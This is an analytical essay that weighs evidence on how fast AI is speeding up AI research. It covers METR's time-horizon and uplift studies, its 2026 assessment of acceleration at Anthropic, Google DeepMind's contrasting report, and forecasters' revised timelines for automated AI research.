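Even a correct horizon for well-specified tasks is weak evidence of how well agents would do the rest of a researcher's job. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), agents inside AI companies could complete projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, as in optimizing code or searching for vulnerabilities, but they were significantly weaker when the work required strategic judgment.

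The capability update that Kinniment and colleagues published on 20 November includes two tests of judgment. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In the other, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, reported that METR employees did not consider any of the designs useful. This is good evidence that models can't yet take over evaluation design from METR's staff. We can't infer much from it about how far they are from doing so, because accounts differ on how close the designs came, and "not useful" could describe either a hopeless design or one that needs another day's work.

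Missing techniques probably explain little of the failure. Researchers have published many benchmarks and criticized their flaws, so a model has plenty to recombine. The difficult part is foreseeing how a system will cheat on a test, or why a high score would mean less than it seems to. An agent also has little chance to learn this as it works, because the task gives no feedback when a design is bad. Agents had a similar problem in the shadow evaluations, where they dropped promising directions after weak tests.

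Developers may still be able to train judgment by collecting experts' ratings of thousands of research plans and rewarding a model for predicting them. The AI Futures Project's August 2026 update cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched "expert humans" in research taste, the skill of telling which ideas are worth pursuing. However, those tasks had checkable answers, which evaluation design lacks.

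In METR's 2025 comparison of domains, horizons for operating a computer were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software but grew at a similar rate. If judgment lagged software by as much, the May 2028 date for a one-year horizon would move to roughly the first half of 2030. Nobody has measured a horizon for judgment, and it may be growing more slowly.

### Research on private and changing code

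AI research inside a laboratory favors agents that learn, because its code and results are private and constantly changing. The most valuable facts, such as why last night's training run failed, are also the newest, so a model's training is unlikely to include them.

An AI laboratory owns its code, its experiment logs and its staff's discussions of what went wrong, and could train its models on them. Records of failed experiments might teach the models some research taste. The laboratory would probably have to keep such a model private, because a public version might reveal its secrets. Outsiders' tests on private codebases would therefore underestimate how well the model worked inside the laboratory.

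The earlier formula can be used to estimate how much retraining could help. Suppose 5% of what a researcher needs to know about the laboratory's work goes out of date every month. Suppose also that a new model's training data ends two months before its release, and that the company uses the model for three months. The share of this knowledge that the model lacks rises from 10% to 25% over those three months, with an average of 17.5%. The table assumes that each 30 minutes of human work requires one piece of knowledge, and that the model has no other gaps and makes no other errors.

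| Retraining | Average share missing | Horizon without in-task learning | Horizon if the agent fills three-quarters of its gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every three months, data two months old at release | 17.5% | 1.8 hours | 7.7 hours |
| Every month, data one month old at release | 7.5% | 4.4 hours | 18 hours |

The rate of 5% a month is invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on it. Faster retraining helps a lot but can never close the gap completely. An agent could fill many of the gaps by reading last week's notes, which is in-task learning only in a minimal sense. A laboratory with good records might not need much more than that from its agents.

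### Measuring the speed-up instead

Because of these uncertainties, some forecasters now rely less on horizons and more on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up people's work. The AI Futures Project forecasts an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August it said it didn't know what time horizon this corresponds to, or whether any finite horizon does. Measuring uplift inside a company avoids part of the problem because the result reflects the private code and missing context that a horizon leaves out, whether the agents learned what they needed or already knew it.

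In the project's simplest model, uplift minus one grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. Forecasts based on horizons and on company revenue gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for confidence. However, the forecasters guessed many of the inputs and acknowledged that they might have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views.

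The starting value also makes a big difference. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound of 1.04, from METR's trials with developers, would delay the date to spring 2030. A survey of Anthropic's employees gave an average of 4, which would bring it forward to September 2027. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls that figure very unlikely if it means, as it appears to, that AI helps Anthropic as much as having all its technical staff do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast.

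Output data are no easier to interpret. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026) inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, though others at METR disagree. Kwa assumed that the code was as good and as concise as before. As a rough illustration, suppose research output is proportional to the cube root of the amount of code, all else equal. Eight times the code then doubles output. But if agents use twice as many lines to do the same thing, the real increase in code is fourfold and output rises by only about 60%.

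An experiment avoids such assumptions. METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave participants eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster, and randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The study doesn't show how much either model helps compared with working without AI. Running time is also easy to measure, and the participants could supply any judgment the models lacked.

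### Two laboratories, two answers

The most detailed evidence on a whole company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent more than eleven weeks on it, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models.

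METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. The published basis for this estimate is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number.

| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
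|---|---|
| Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably contributed to its start in late 2025.

Outsiders can check only part of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR also says that much of what it saw could be interpreted in more than one way. The public record alone makes a weaker case. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement) concedes that someone who looks only at released models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change of pace, but the unreleased models rule out that reading.

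The index consists of benchmark scores, so the uncertainty about coverage applies to it too. If Anthropic's models now help build training environments, the index could rise faster even if no model had become better at learning during a task. That would still be AI speeding up AI development. It would work best on tasks that programs can score, and METR limited its main conclusion to well-specified tasks.

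Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The laboratory's internal capability index had risen steadily, and Google DeepMind attributed the unusually high score of Gemini 4 Argon to more computing power and organizational investment.

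According to The News International (2026), however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said in an interview on 29 November that recursive self-improvement, by which he meant AI helping to build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The two statements may describe different models, since the company released several in between, or Kavukcuoglu may have been using a looser standard than the report's. AI can also help with many parts of a company's work without changing its overall pace, if something else, such as computing power for experiments, limits that pace. An interview remark is weaker evidence than a measured trend, but it does make the October report a poor guide to how Google DeepMind sees its position now.

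### Forecasts for 2027 and for the 2030s

METR's assessment changed the AI Futures Project's forecasts within a week. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) combined the twofold pace with the 80% share and concluded that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 (roughly 2^0.8). That put real-world progress five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In August the group had judged progress to be 10 to 30% slower than in the scenario.

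The group now considers a Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Previously, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Brendan Halstead, whose forecast moved furthest, gave a 40% chance in August that even the Automated Coder would not exist by January 2030.

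This is a large change to base mainly on one estimate. If the 80% share is right, AI is speeding up progress by a factor of only 1.2 at METR's lower figure of 1.3, and by 2.4 at its upper figure of 3. The authors published quickly and warned that the modeling might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

Other forecasters have also moved their dates earlier. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. It also reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon.

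Most of the longer forecasts predate the assessment. The post *METR time horizons*, from early 2026, gave a median of three years to human-level AI and predicted that the trend would slow once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing power. According to *The scariest chart in AI*, from the newsletter Natural 20, a METR model gave a median of 2032 for automating 99% of AI research and development. That date is later than 2027 partly because the milestones differ. A company might prefer its AI researchers to human ones well before AI can do 99% of the work.

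Anyone who still expects automated research in the 2030s has to explain why the acceleration at Anthropic won't continue. The acceleration might be confined to work that programs can score, as the judgment tasks suggest, or it might run into limits on computing power. Mowshowitz reports that METR observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.
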